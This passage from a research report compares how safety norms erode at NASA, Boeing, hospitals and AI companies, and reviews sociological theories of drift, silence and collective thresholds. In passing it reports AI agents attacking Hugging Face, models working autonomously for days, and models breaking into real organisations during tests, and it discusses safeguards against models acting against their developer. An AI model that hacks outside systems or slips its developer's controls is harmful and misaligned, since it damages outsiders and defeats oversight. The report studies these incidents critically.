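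Staff who stay, or who leave without saying why, are harder to interpret, because they may keep quiet out of either contentment or fear. After the board tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023, an investigation cleared him, but the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Wang and 1,385 others at AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and she guessed that they made up 8–10% of the staff at the leading developers. If she is right, concern extends well beyond the people who resign, though the petition doesn't show why the other roughly 90% didn't sign.

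Company reports are most reliable when they contain admissions that hurt the company. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent the signals of May and June, so outsiders can be fairly confident that it had them, but much less confident that there were no others. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's account contains nothing about its employees' reasoning, which anyone studying the organisation would most want to read. The two employees' emails became public only through a newspaper, about a month later. In a letter of 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats complained that OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from him on 31 August.

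Nobody outside OpenAI has yet been able to read its internal documents and question its staff as extensively as the Rogers Commission did at NASA or the House committee did at Boeing. California may come closest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, blaming the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident, had engaged constructively with his office, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has tested the allegations, but if the case goes ahead, a judge could order OpenAI to hand over the emails and internal records.

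## How AI companies rewrote their safety commitments

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each dropped or weakened a promise in a new version of a safety or ethics policy. Each company gave reasons, some of which are good. Changes to written promises are easier to check than changes in practice, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. It is hard to say whether OpenAI's monitoring of its tests got worse, for example, because nobody outside the company knows how strict it used to be.

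### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Most of the promises are to put certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

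One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, against misuse and model theft. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The burden of proof therefore lay with the people who wanted to go ahead, as it normally did at NASA before the *Challenger* teleconference.

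### Anthropic's pledge to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
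|---|---|---|
| Main pledge | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | To carry out its own safety plans whatever rivals do, and recommend stronger measures to the whole industry |
| When it would stop | Pause training if a model needs ASL-3 security that isn't yet in place | Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
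| If rivals are less careful | Might lower its own required safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| Reporting | Summaries when it deploys a model | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic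 cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company doesn't necessarily make the world safer. But any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use it, and most probably think they are. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

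The three reasons show that the old standard was difficult to apply and might have become impossible to meet, but they aren't evidence that the new one is safe. Without such evidence, dropping the pledge probably counts as norm erosion, at least on paper. Anthropic acknowledged the change openly. It said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

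The old pledge was also weaker than it sounds. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected to find interim safeguards in almost every case, so stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". A footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Some of the new rules are stricter. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, must now both approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

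### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) replaced a trial version from 2023. In announcing it, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

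Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, though the footnote in Anthropic's policy already contained much the same idea, without the last condition. That condition does limit OpenAI, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company at the frontier. If that company has almost none, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet the last condition. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether that condition was met.

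OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's main risks. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive" and quoted the old version's highest threshold for persuasion, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. Such a model seems capable of causing severe harm.

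The AI policy newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covered the risk that OpenAI's models might act against the company during internal use. The newsletter still judged the framework "totally inadequate", and not much of a commitment, because OpenAI rarely said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

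*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the framework obliges OpenAI to do. It borrows a method from the study of objects that sorts an object's effects on its user by strength. For example, a car that chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt counts as requesting it, while a car that won't start until then counts as demanding it. The paper sorts OpenAI's clauses in the same way and checks the risks the framework covers against a list of 24 categories drawn from published research.

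Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework requests tests in only three of 24 categories and requires none. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the internal safety advisory group, sets its resources, and can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework doesn't guarantee any measure to reduce risk.

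This result comes partly from the method. The paper calls the framework "nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. It also acknowledges that OpenAI tests for many risks outside the framework. The paper's claim that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities is weak evidence of a decline, because OpenAI had already released such a model, o1, under the old version. The finding about the chief executive is stronger. It means that a release can go ahead over the advisory group's objection unless the board steps in, whereas Thiokol's objection could have stopped a launch until its managers withdrew it.

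### Google's weapons pledge

Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed things the company would not build, including weapons and surveillance tools that violate international norms. On 4 February 2025, Google published a new version without the list. In the new version, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

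Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead and work with companies to support national security. Many people outside Google sincerely hold this view, but the new principles replaced a flat refusal with a judgment that Google makes case by case. The 2018 list had existed largely because employees were unwilling to leave that judgment to managers.

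### Learning or competition

Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether a revision followed new safety information, which suggests learning, or a competitive event, which suggests erosion. The table lists both kinds of event for the three revisions.

| Revision | Competition, business and politics | Safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 4 February 2025 | OpenAI had announced work with a defence company two months earlier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model two weeks earlier | No new evidence about weapons in Google's explanation |
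| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | OpenAI released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day | OpenAI had found that its "low" and "medium" risk levels played no part in its work |
| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Anthropic expected rivals to advance without strong safeguards, and saw little prospect of federal regulation | Biology tests were inconclusive, and Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out a threshold for automated AI research |

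The Decoder adds that OpenAI's revision came shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

The table is only weak evidence for competition, even though competition seems to explain it better, clearly so for Google. AI companies compete all the time, so a revision can easily follow a competitive event by chance. If important competitive events happened at random about once a month, the chance of at least one in the 30 days before any given revision would be 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. All three revisions would then follow such an event about a quarter of the time, even if competition had nothing to do with them. It would take seven revisions in a row to bring that chance below 5%, or 21 if there were two events a month. These three are also a biased sample, because critics picked them out for being weaker.

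Anthropic's revision shows another problem with relying on dates. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The revision therefore did follow new safety information, but the information was that models were getting closer to a dangerous level, which would normally be a reason to tighten a rule. Anthropic said that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. A critic could say that Anthropic removed the pledge just as the pledge might have started to matter.

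The direction of a change therefore matters as well as its timing. Barkett and colleagues predict that if companies are normalising deviance, their policies will become more permissive and their clauses about competitors more entrenched, whereas if companies are learning, they will qualify or strengthen their thresholds. Anthropic's policy fits the first prediction on competitors, because its clause about them went from a footnote to an appendix and became the main reason for the 2026 rewrite.

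Its other revisions are harder to classify. Anthropic lists nine versions up to July 2026:

- In October 2024, it doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It had also just missed the old deadline by three days.
- In May 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that this hardly affected the risk. It put ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time that same month, so it may also have been adjusting the rule to what it could achieve.
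- In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers.
- In July 2026, it stopped promising to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised to show them to at least 200. The same update required public versions to indicate where it had removed material.

Two people scoring this list for strictness could easily disagree about half of it.

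The public record fits both readings, so Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun". They think that telling the two apart needs evidence nobody has yet. Internal drafts would help most, because they would show whether the safety argument for a change came before or after the decision.

### The "Critical" threshold

A company can also weaken a promise without editing it, by interpreting its thresholds narrowly. Critics accused OpenAI of this after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness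 Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not specified these safeguards when it published the framework.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several people who thought the models had crossed the threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the definition suggested they had. But he thought this could be disputed, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack may not have included the most severe kind. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the definition, a spokesperson didn't answer directly and said the company was conducting a thorough review.

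OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model, implying that the models behind the July attack had not reached that level. That may be correct, since one successful attack doesn't show that a model can break into many well-defended systems. But the second part of the definition requires only one target, and whether Hugging Face was "well-defended" is a matter of opinion. If the critics are right, OpenAI should have halted development about six weeks before it declared any model Critical. It paused some but not all training during those weeks.

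A similar dispute had arisen in February 2026, when critics said OpenAI had skipped safeguards against a model misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI replied that these applied only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said the model in question, GPT-5.3-Codex, had not shown. The wording was already unclear in April 2025, when *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said only that high hacking ability would "probably" trigger those safeguards. OpenAI may therefore not have invented its reading for the occasion, but the wording allowed more than one. The July models reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI would find it much harder to defend them the same way.

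### Pauses and dissent at Anthropic

Anthropic's conduct in the summer of 2026 is evidence that safety norms did not simply decline. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. It did this six months after dropping its general pledge to pause, though in April it had added a line to the policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate.

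A company can therefore weaken a written rule and still stop work. But Anthropic's pauses covered only part of its work and, like OpenAI's, came after harm to outsiders, whereas its old pledge was meant to make it stop before anything went wrong.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. This fits the reasoning behind version 3.0, under which Anthropic would slow down with its rivals but would not promise to do so alone. Critics of version 3.0 can fairly reply that every other company could use the same reasoning to wait for its rivals.

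Some Anthropic staff were still worried. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, so leaving probably cost him a lot of money, as leaving OpenAI had cost Kokotajlo. His resignation doesn't show whether Anthropic's standards had fallen or had never been high enough for him.

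### What the law had made binding

By December 2026, the law required the largest developers to have a safety framework, but did not require that it include the promises critics most wanted them to keep. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires them to publish and follow a framework, and to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing it. The European Union has required frontier developers to adopt such a policy since August 2025, according to Nolan. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. GovAI traces all three laws partly to the companies' own voluntary frameworks.

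But the companies have kept their legal duties separate from their voluntary promises. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under the EU's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework still describes its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Regulators would therefore probably find the compliance documents easier to enforce than the pledges that made the voluntary frameworks well known. None of these laws required Anthropic to keep its pledge to pause, or Google to keep refusing to build weapons. SB 53 requires developers to explain why they changed their frameworks, but the reason doesn't have to be about safety.

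## Why standards slip: sociological explanations and experiments

People who lower a standard can usually give a reason. Thiokol's engineers pointed out that damaged O-rings had held, and Anthropic pointed out that its thresholds were ambiguous. Researchers who study organisations have tried to explain why such reasons persuade capable colleagues, and why those who aren't persuaded so often keep quiet or leave. Each explanation fits at least one case well, but none fits them all.

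### Drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who began by designing safety systems for industrial plants, thought that accident investigators paid too much attention to individual mistakes. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as bounded on three sides. The company goes bankrupt if work crosses the first boundary, the workload becomes unbearable past the second, and the work is unsafe past the third. Managers push staff away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to push the work towards the safety boundary.

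People often can't see how close that boundary is, because dangerous systems have several layers of protection and skipping one has no visible effect. Suppose a ferry has three independent protections, each of which fails on one voyage in a hundred, and an accident happens only if all three fail. The risk is then one in a million per voyage. If the crew stops using one protection, the risk rises a hundredfold to one in 10,000, but they still have about a 90% chance of completing the next 1,000 voyages safely. They would therefore learn almost nothing from experience about how much risk they had added.

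Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on what people in other departments have done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes a shipyard that added heavy equipment, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, time pressure from managers, and a transfer to a port where the crew had to dock differently. The people responsible were each trying to save money or time in their own part of the business, and none could easily see the combined effect.

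Boeing fits this account of drift best. Different people there cut testing, made MCAS more powerful and had it left out of the manual, and none of them put the facts together. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it, but some people at Boeing had already seen that boundary when a test pilot responded slowly to MCAS. Drift doesn't explain why those who knew of that test didn't tell the FAA.

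Rasmussen also observed that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can disrupt an office by obeying every rule. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice. A broken rule is weak evidence that standards have fallen unless the investigator also knows how often people broke it in the past, and how often they break it where there has been no accident.

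Safety campaigns can counter the drift, but Rasmussen thought they work only while their pressure continues. This may partly explain why NASA came to accept foam damage after its 1986 reforms. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. However, the simulation uses Rasmussen's own assumptions, so it shows that they are consistent with one another but doesn't show that real companies behave this way.

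### How a practice outlasts the people who started it

Drift doesn't explain why a practice continues after the people who began it have left. Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, argue that three processes keep a corrupt practice going. The first corrupt decision becomes a routine (institutionalisation), the group accepts excuses that might not convince an outsider (rationalisation), and newcomers learn to see the practice as normal (socialisation).

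Anand's *Business As Usual*, from the University of Arkansas, describes a pharmacy chain that had about 10% of its claims wrongly refused by Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people. An official at the chain decided to submit every tenth claim twice. His excuse was that the company took no more than Medicare owed it. It was quite a good excuse, because if Medicare also refused a tenth of the duplicates, the company would collect payment for 99 of every 100 genuine claims. The duplicates were still fraudulent, and clerks kept entering them long after he had left, without knowing why.

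The theory also predicts that when newcomers object, colleagues will first put their doubts down to inexperience and press them to conform. If that fails, colleagues will mock or exclude them until they leave.

This describes the later years of the Tuskegee study well. Officials who had not designed it inherited a routine of examinations, burial payments and published papers, along with the excuse that the men would not have received treatment anyway. Peter Buxtun objected, was reprimanded and eventually left, much as the theory predicts. But the Tuskegee doctors had deceived the men from the start, so the theory explains how a low standard survived there rather than how a higher one fell. Jenkins and Delbridge applied the theory to a similar case, a company whose staff had accepted lying as part of the job since it was founded.

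Ashforth and Anand's theory explains less well how the first corrupt act comes about. Anand says that in most instances the behaviour "creeps up on people", but experiments testing this have produced conflicting results.

### Why colleagues stay silent

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) explain why whole workforces keep quiet about problems that everybody knows about. They trace this mainly to senior managers, who may fear criticism, particularly from people below them, and may believe that employees are self-interested, that those at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Such managers don't ask for bad news and tend to react badly when they get it.

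Employees then work out together what is safe to say, often from poor information. *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter version of the article, describes someone who disagrees openly and soon afterwards misses a promotion. The two events may be unrelated, but colleagues may connect them, and the story spreads. Managers can mistake the silence for agreement. Even a manager who sincerely invites criticism may not get any for some time.

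In interviews with working MBA students, Morrison and Milliken found that 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, which summarises a 2003 study based on 40 interviews, says the study's findings need testing on a larger group of employees. The 85% is also less alarming than it sounds, because it counts anyone who had felt this way even once in their career. A survey of 845 line managers is more informative about ordinary conditions. Only 29% of the first-level supervisors surveyed thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

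Of the cases, Bristol fits the theory best, because the critics stayed quiet even at a dinner arranged so that they could talk freely. Bolsin raised his concerns elsewhere, but the theory explains both his superiors' reluctance to hear him and his colleagues' silence. It explains the *Challenger* launch much less well, because Thiokol's engineers argued for hours and their managers overruled them.

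### What happens when the critics leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse, leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks. This was partly because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks and no longer complained.

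A safety norm can weaken if the people who care most about it resign first, because those who remain are less likely to object and have fewer allies when they do. But being able to leave also gives employees influence, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might go. Those who stay may still have little influence. Hirschman discussed officials in President Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and then ignore.

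OpenAI is the obvious case for testing Hirschman's idea. Several of its best-known safety staff left in 2024, including Leike and Kokotajlo, who said they left because they no longer trusted the company's direction. Leike's resignation was both exit and voice because he explained his reasons publicly, and it may have put more pressure on OpenAI than another internal complaint would have. It is not known whether his departure weakened those who stayed. Two employees later emailed top executives about monitoring, so at least some people were still willing to object. A test would have to count such objections before and after the departures and find out who replaced the people who left.

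### Ten engineers and one skipped check

If each engineer watches what the others do, a small change in who works in a group can change how all of its members behave. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter worked this out mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must do something before that person joins in. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to apply to any choice between two options whose advantages or drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each one.

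Suppose ten engineers each have to carry out a tedious safety check, and each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must skip the check before they will too. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The engineer with a threshold of 0 skips the check even though nobody else has. The engineer with a threshold of 1 sees this and skips it too, which is enough for the next, and eventually all ten have stopped checking.

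If the second engineer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first engineer would still skip the check, but the other nine would go on checking because each would skip it only after at least two others had. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, and a survey of the engineers' attitudes would barely distinguish the two groups.

In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of the group skipping the check at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, then

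*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The spread can get stuck at a gap in the thresholds, which an average doesn't reveal. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. An inquiry into the first group of engineers would probably blame a careless culture, although nine of the ten would have kept checking if everyone else had. An inquiry into the second would probably blame one careless engineer and praise the rest, although one more lapse would have led them to stop checking too.

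Hirschman's point about exit can be added to this model. The second group's thresholds can be read as shares of the workforce: 0%, 20%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. At first, one engineer in ten (10%) skips the check, so nobody follows. Then the five strictest engineers, those with thresholds of 50% or more, resign and the company doesn't replace them. The same lone engineer now makes up 20% of the group, so the two colleagues with 20% thresholds start skipping the check, and the last two then follow. All five remaining engineers now skip the check, though their thresholds haven't changed.

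People are less predictable than this. They forget checks they meant to do, and sometimes do checks that everyone else has dropped. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness of this kind to simulated groups of 100, and most of the unpredictability in the results disappeared. The second group of engineers shows one reason. Once one of the nine careful engineers skips a check by accident, two people have skipped it, and the rest will follow in turn. If each of the nine has a 2% chance of such a lapse in any week, there is about a 99% chance of at least one lapse within six months.

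Chance differences between groups may therefore matter a great deal over a few weeks but much less over several years. A norm that survives for a decade probably has more protecting it than a lucky gap in the thresholds. For instance, colleagues may correct an accidental lapse before anyone copies it, a possibility the simple model leaves out.

Granovetter's article contained no empirical test, and nobody has measured the thresholds of the people in the historical cases. But in the model, a norm can collapse suddenly without a sudden change in people's views, which may help explain the German medical associations' unanimous votes in 1933. The model also applies to refusal. At Bristol, two nurses stopped assisting at switch operations and no surgeon joined them. If one senior doctor had been willing to be the third to refuse, others might have followed.

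### Near misses in the laboratory

Case studies can't show whether surviving a danger makes people bolder, because the people at NASA who saw flights return safely were also under pressure from schedules, budgets and demanding managers. An experiment can separate these influences. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented a failure. People rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure.

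Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather or stop to protect the rover. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option, apparently because the danger felt smaller to them.

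It can be reasonable to judge a risk lower after a safe outcome. An engineer who doesn't know how dangerous a storm is, for example, can take a safe passage as some evidence that it is mild. The experiment largely avoids this problem because both groups had the same failure data, but NASA's engineers had no such agreed figures. They could learn something about how much damage an O-ring could survive when a flight returned with a damaged one, but they inferred much more than the evidence supported.

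The effect also depends on how people describe what happened. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports later experiments about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that had not occurred took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. If this also holds in organisations, what an incident is called matters a good deal. Marshall's booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, which made each damaged ring look like a success.

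### A slope or a cliff

The engineers in these experiments had misjudged a risk, but they didn't think they were doing anything wrong. Welsh and colleagues (2015) studied people who do know. In the four studies reported in *The Slippery Slope*, participants had repeated chances to behave dishonestly over several rounds. They behaved worse when the temptation grew gradually than when it arrived all at once. Welsh and colleagues propose that this happens through moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. A small offence is easy to excuse, and the excuse can then be stretched to cover a slightly larger one. Participants' behaviour slipped less when the researchers had first encouraged them to focus on avoiding bad outcomes.

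Nils Köbis and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2017. They also ran four experiments, but used a game in which players could bribe an official. As Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, they challenged the idea that corruption normally develops gradually. Players were more likely to commit a severe act of corruption when they could do so immediately than when they had to work up to it through smaller ones. The severe act paid the same either way, so a bigger reward can't explain the difference.

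Both results could be right, because the temptations were different. Even a small bribe is plainly a bribe, so someone who works up to a large one has to excuse several acts that they know to be wrong, whereas someone who takes a single big opportunity has to excuse only one and can call it an exception. Small steps probably do most to draw people into wrongdoing when they hardly notice that they have crossed a line.

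Both results could also hold for the same temptation. Suppose a corrupt scheme has three steps, the last of which is the serious one. Seventy per cent of people agree to the first step, 80% of those agree to the second, and 90% of those agree to the third. Each step has made the next one easier, as Welsh and colleagues would expect, but only about 50% of people (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) take all three. If 60% would have accepted the serious act straight away, the abrupt offer produces more corruption, even though people who had taken the first two steps were much more willing to take the third. Someone who studied only the people who took all three steps would see how readily they had agreed but miss everyone who had refused along the way.

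Historians similarly disagree about whether German medicine declined gradually or changed suddenly in 1933. The experiments can't settle this, but they make a sudden change more plausible, because the associations' leaders had a single large opportunity, an obvious reward and a ready excuse in the national mood. Neither experiment on dishonesty fits the O-ring case well, since hardly anyone who approved those flights thought that doing so was an offence.

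### An hour in the laboratory, years in an institution

Random assignment gives these experiments a major advantage over the inquiries. The Rogers Commission could study only a launch that had failed, whereas Dillon and Tinsley could compare people who had heard of a near miss with otherwise similar people who had not. They can therefore say with more confidence that near misses cause people to take risks, at least in the task they used.

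It is much harder to say how large such an effect would be at NASA or in a hospital. Participants in a typical laboratory task decide alone, in one sitting, for small stakes. The task leaves out most of what the sociologists describe, such as other departments to rely on, veterans who explain how things are done, and managers who will remember an objection when deciding promotions. Some of these influences could strengthen the effect and others could weaken it. For instance, a colleague who remembers the original rule might remind everyone else of it.

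Another difficulty is that the experiments cover so little time. Suppose that each safe flight reduced engineers' concern about a defect by 5%. So small a change would be hard to detect in one experiment, but by *Challenger*'s last launch, the shuttle programme's 25th, 24 such reductions would have left only about 29% of the original concern. If concern recovered between flights, there might be almost no overall decline. A study of a single decision can't distinguish these possibilities, and even the several rounds in Welsh and colleagues' study cover a very short time compared with the nine years between the first warnings about the joint and the accident.

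To find out, researchers would have to follow many similar institutions for years, including ones where nothing went wrong, and record what each accepted at the time. They would also need to know who joined and left. Hospitals could probably provide such records more easily than AI companies, since there are far more hospitals and many do the same operations.

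## The order of events across the cases

Without a study that follows many similar institutions for years, the best way to learn how safety norms erode is to compare the seven cases and see whether the same things happened in the same order.

### A sequence of seven steps

The sequence below is this report's own synthesis of the seven cases. Several steps come from Vaughan's account of NASA, and nobody has tested the sequence as a whole.

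1. Pressure rises, from a schedule, a budget or a rival.
2. Someone makes an exception to the standard.
3. Nothing goes wrong, and people start judging new exceptions against the last one.
4. Critics have to prove danger, and those who want to go ahead no longer have to prove safety.
5. Critics fall silent, leave or lose their posts.
6. The organisation changes its written rule to match what people already do.
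7. An outside authority acts.

In the table, "documented" means records or testimony clearly show the step. "Disputed" means the evidence is thin or people disagree about what it shows, and "absent" means there is no good evidence of the step. The row for American research mainly concerns the Tuskegee study.

| Case | Pressure | Exception | New baseline | Critics must prove danger | Critics silent or gone | Written rule changed | Outsiders act |
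|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Boeing | Documented | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Documented |
| German medicine | Documented | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| American research | Documented | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Documented | Absent | Documented |
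| Bristol | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Documented | Documented | Absent | Documented |
| OpenAI's safety staff | Documented | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Documented | Disputed | Documented |
| AI companies' policies | Documented | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Documented | Absent |

Another reader could reasonably change several of these marks. Boeing's exception, for instance, is disputed because the FAA's draft review found the company had complied with the certification rules. The loss of critics at OpenAI counts as documented because safety staff resigned or lost their jobs, though they and the company disagree about why.

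*Challenger* is the only case that shows all seven steps, partly because Vaughan's study of it supplied several of them. Even there, the steps did not follow the listed order. NASA waived its written requirement for a backup seal in March 1983, nearly three years before Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was dangerous. The steps are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a timetable.

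Pressure appears in six cases, and critics clearly fell silent or left in five. But most organisations are under pressure and lose some critics without having a disaster, so we can conclude little from either step alone. Vaughan's "normalisation of deviance" corresponds to the middle of the sequence. The evidence for that stage is clear only at NASA, so her idea may describe fewer failures than its popularity suggests.

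### Where the sequence breaks down

German medicine fits this order least well. Its two largest associations asked for a sterilisation law in November 1932, before the practice it would permit had become routine. The government that stepped in a few months later enforced the lower standard.

American researchers had no common standard to make exceptions to. Doctors had never applied their rules to the men in the Tuskegee study, so nobody had to relax a rule to keep it going.

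The AI companies changed their written promises early and in public. Some of those promises, such as Anthropic's pledge to pause, were about models that didn't exist yet, so staff had few chances to make quiet exceptions in their daily work. Publishing the changes allowed outsiders to object, though they had no power to stop them, whereas the critics at Thiokol and Bristol had to argue in private.

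### How long it took, and who stepped in

The table measures the time between an early warning and the arrival of outsiders who were willing to act on it.

| Case | Early warning | Outsiders step in | Gap | What brought them in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
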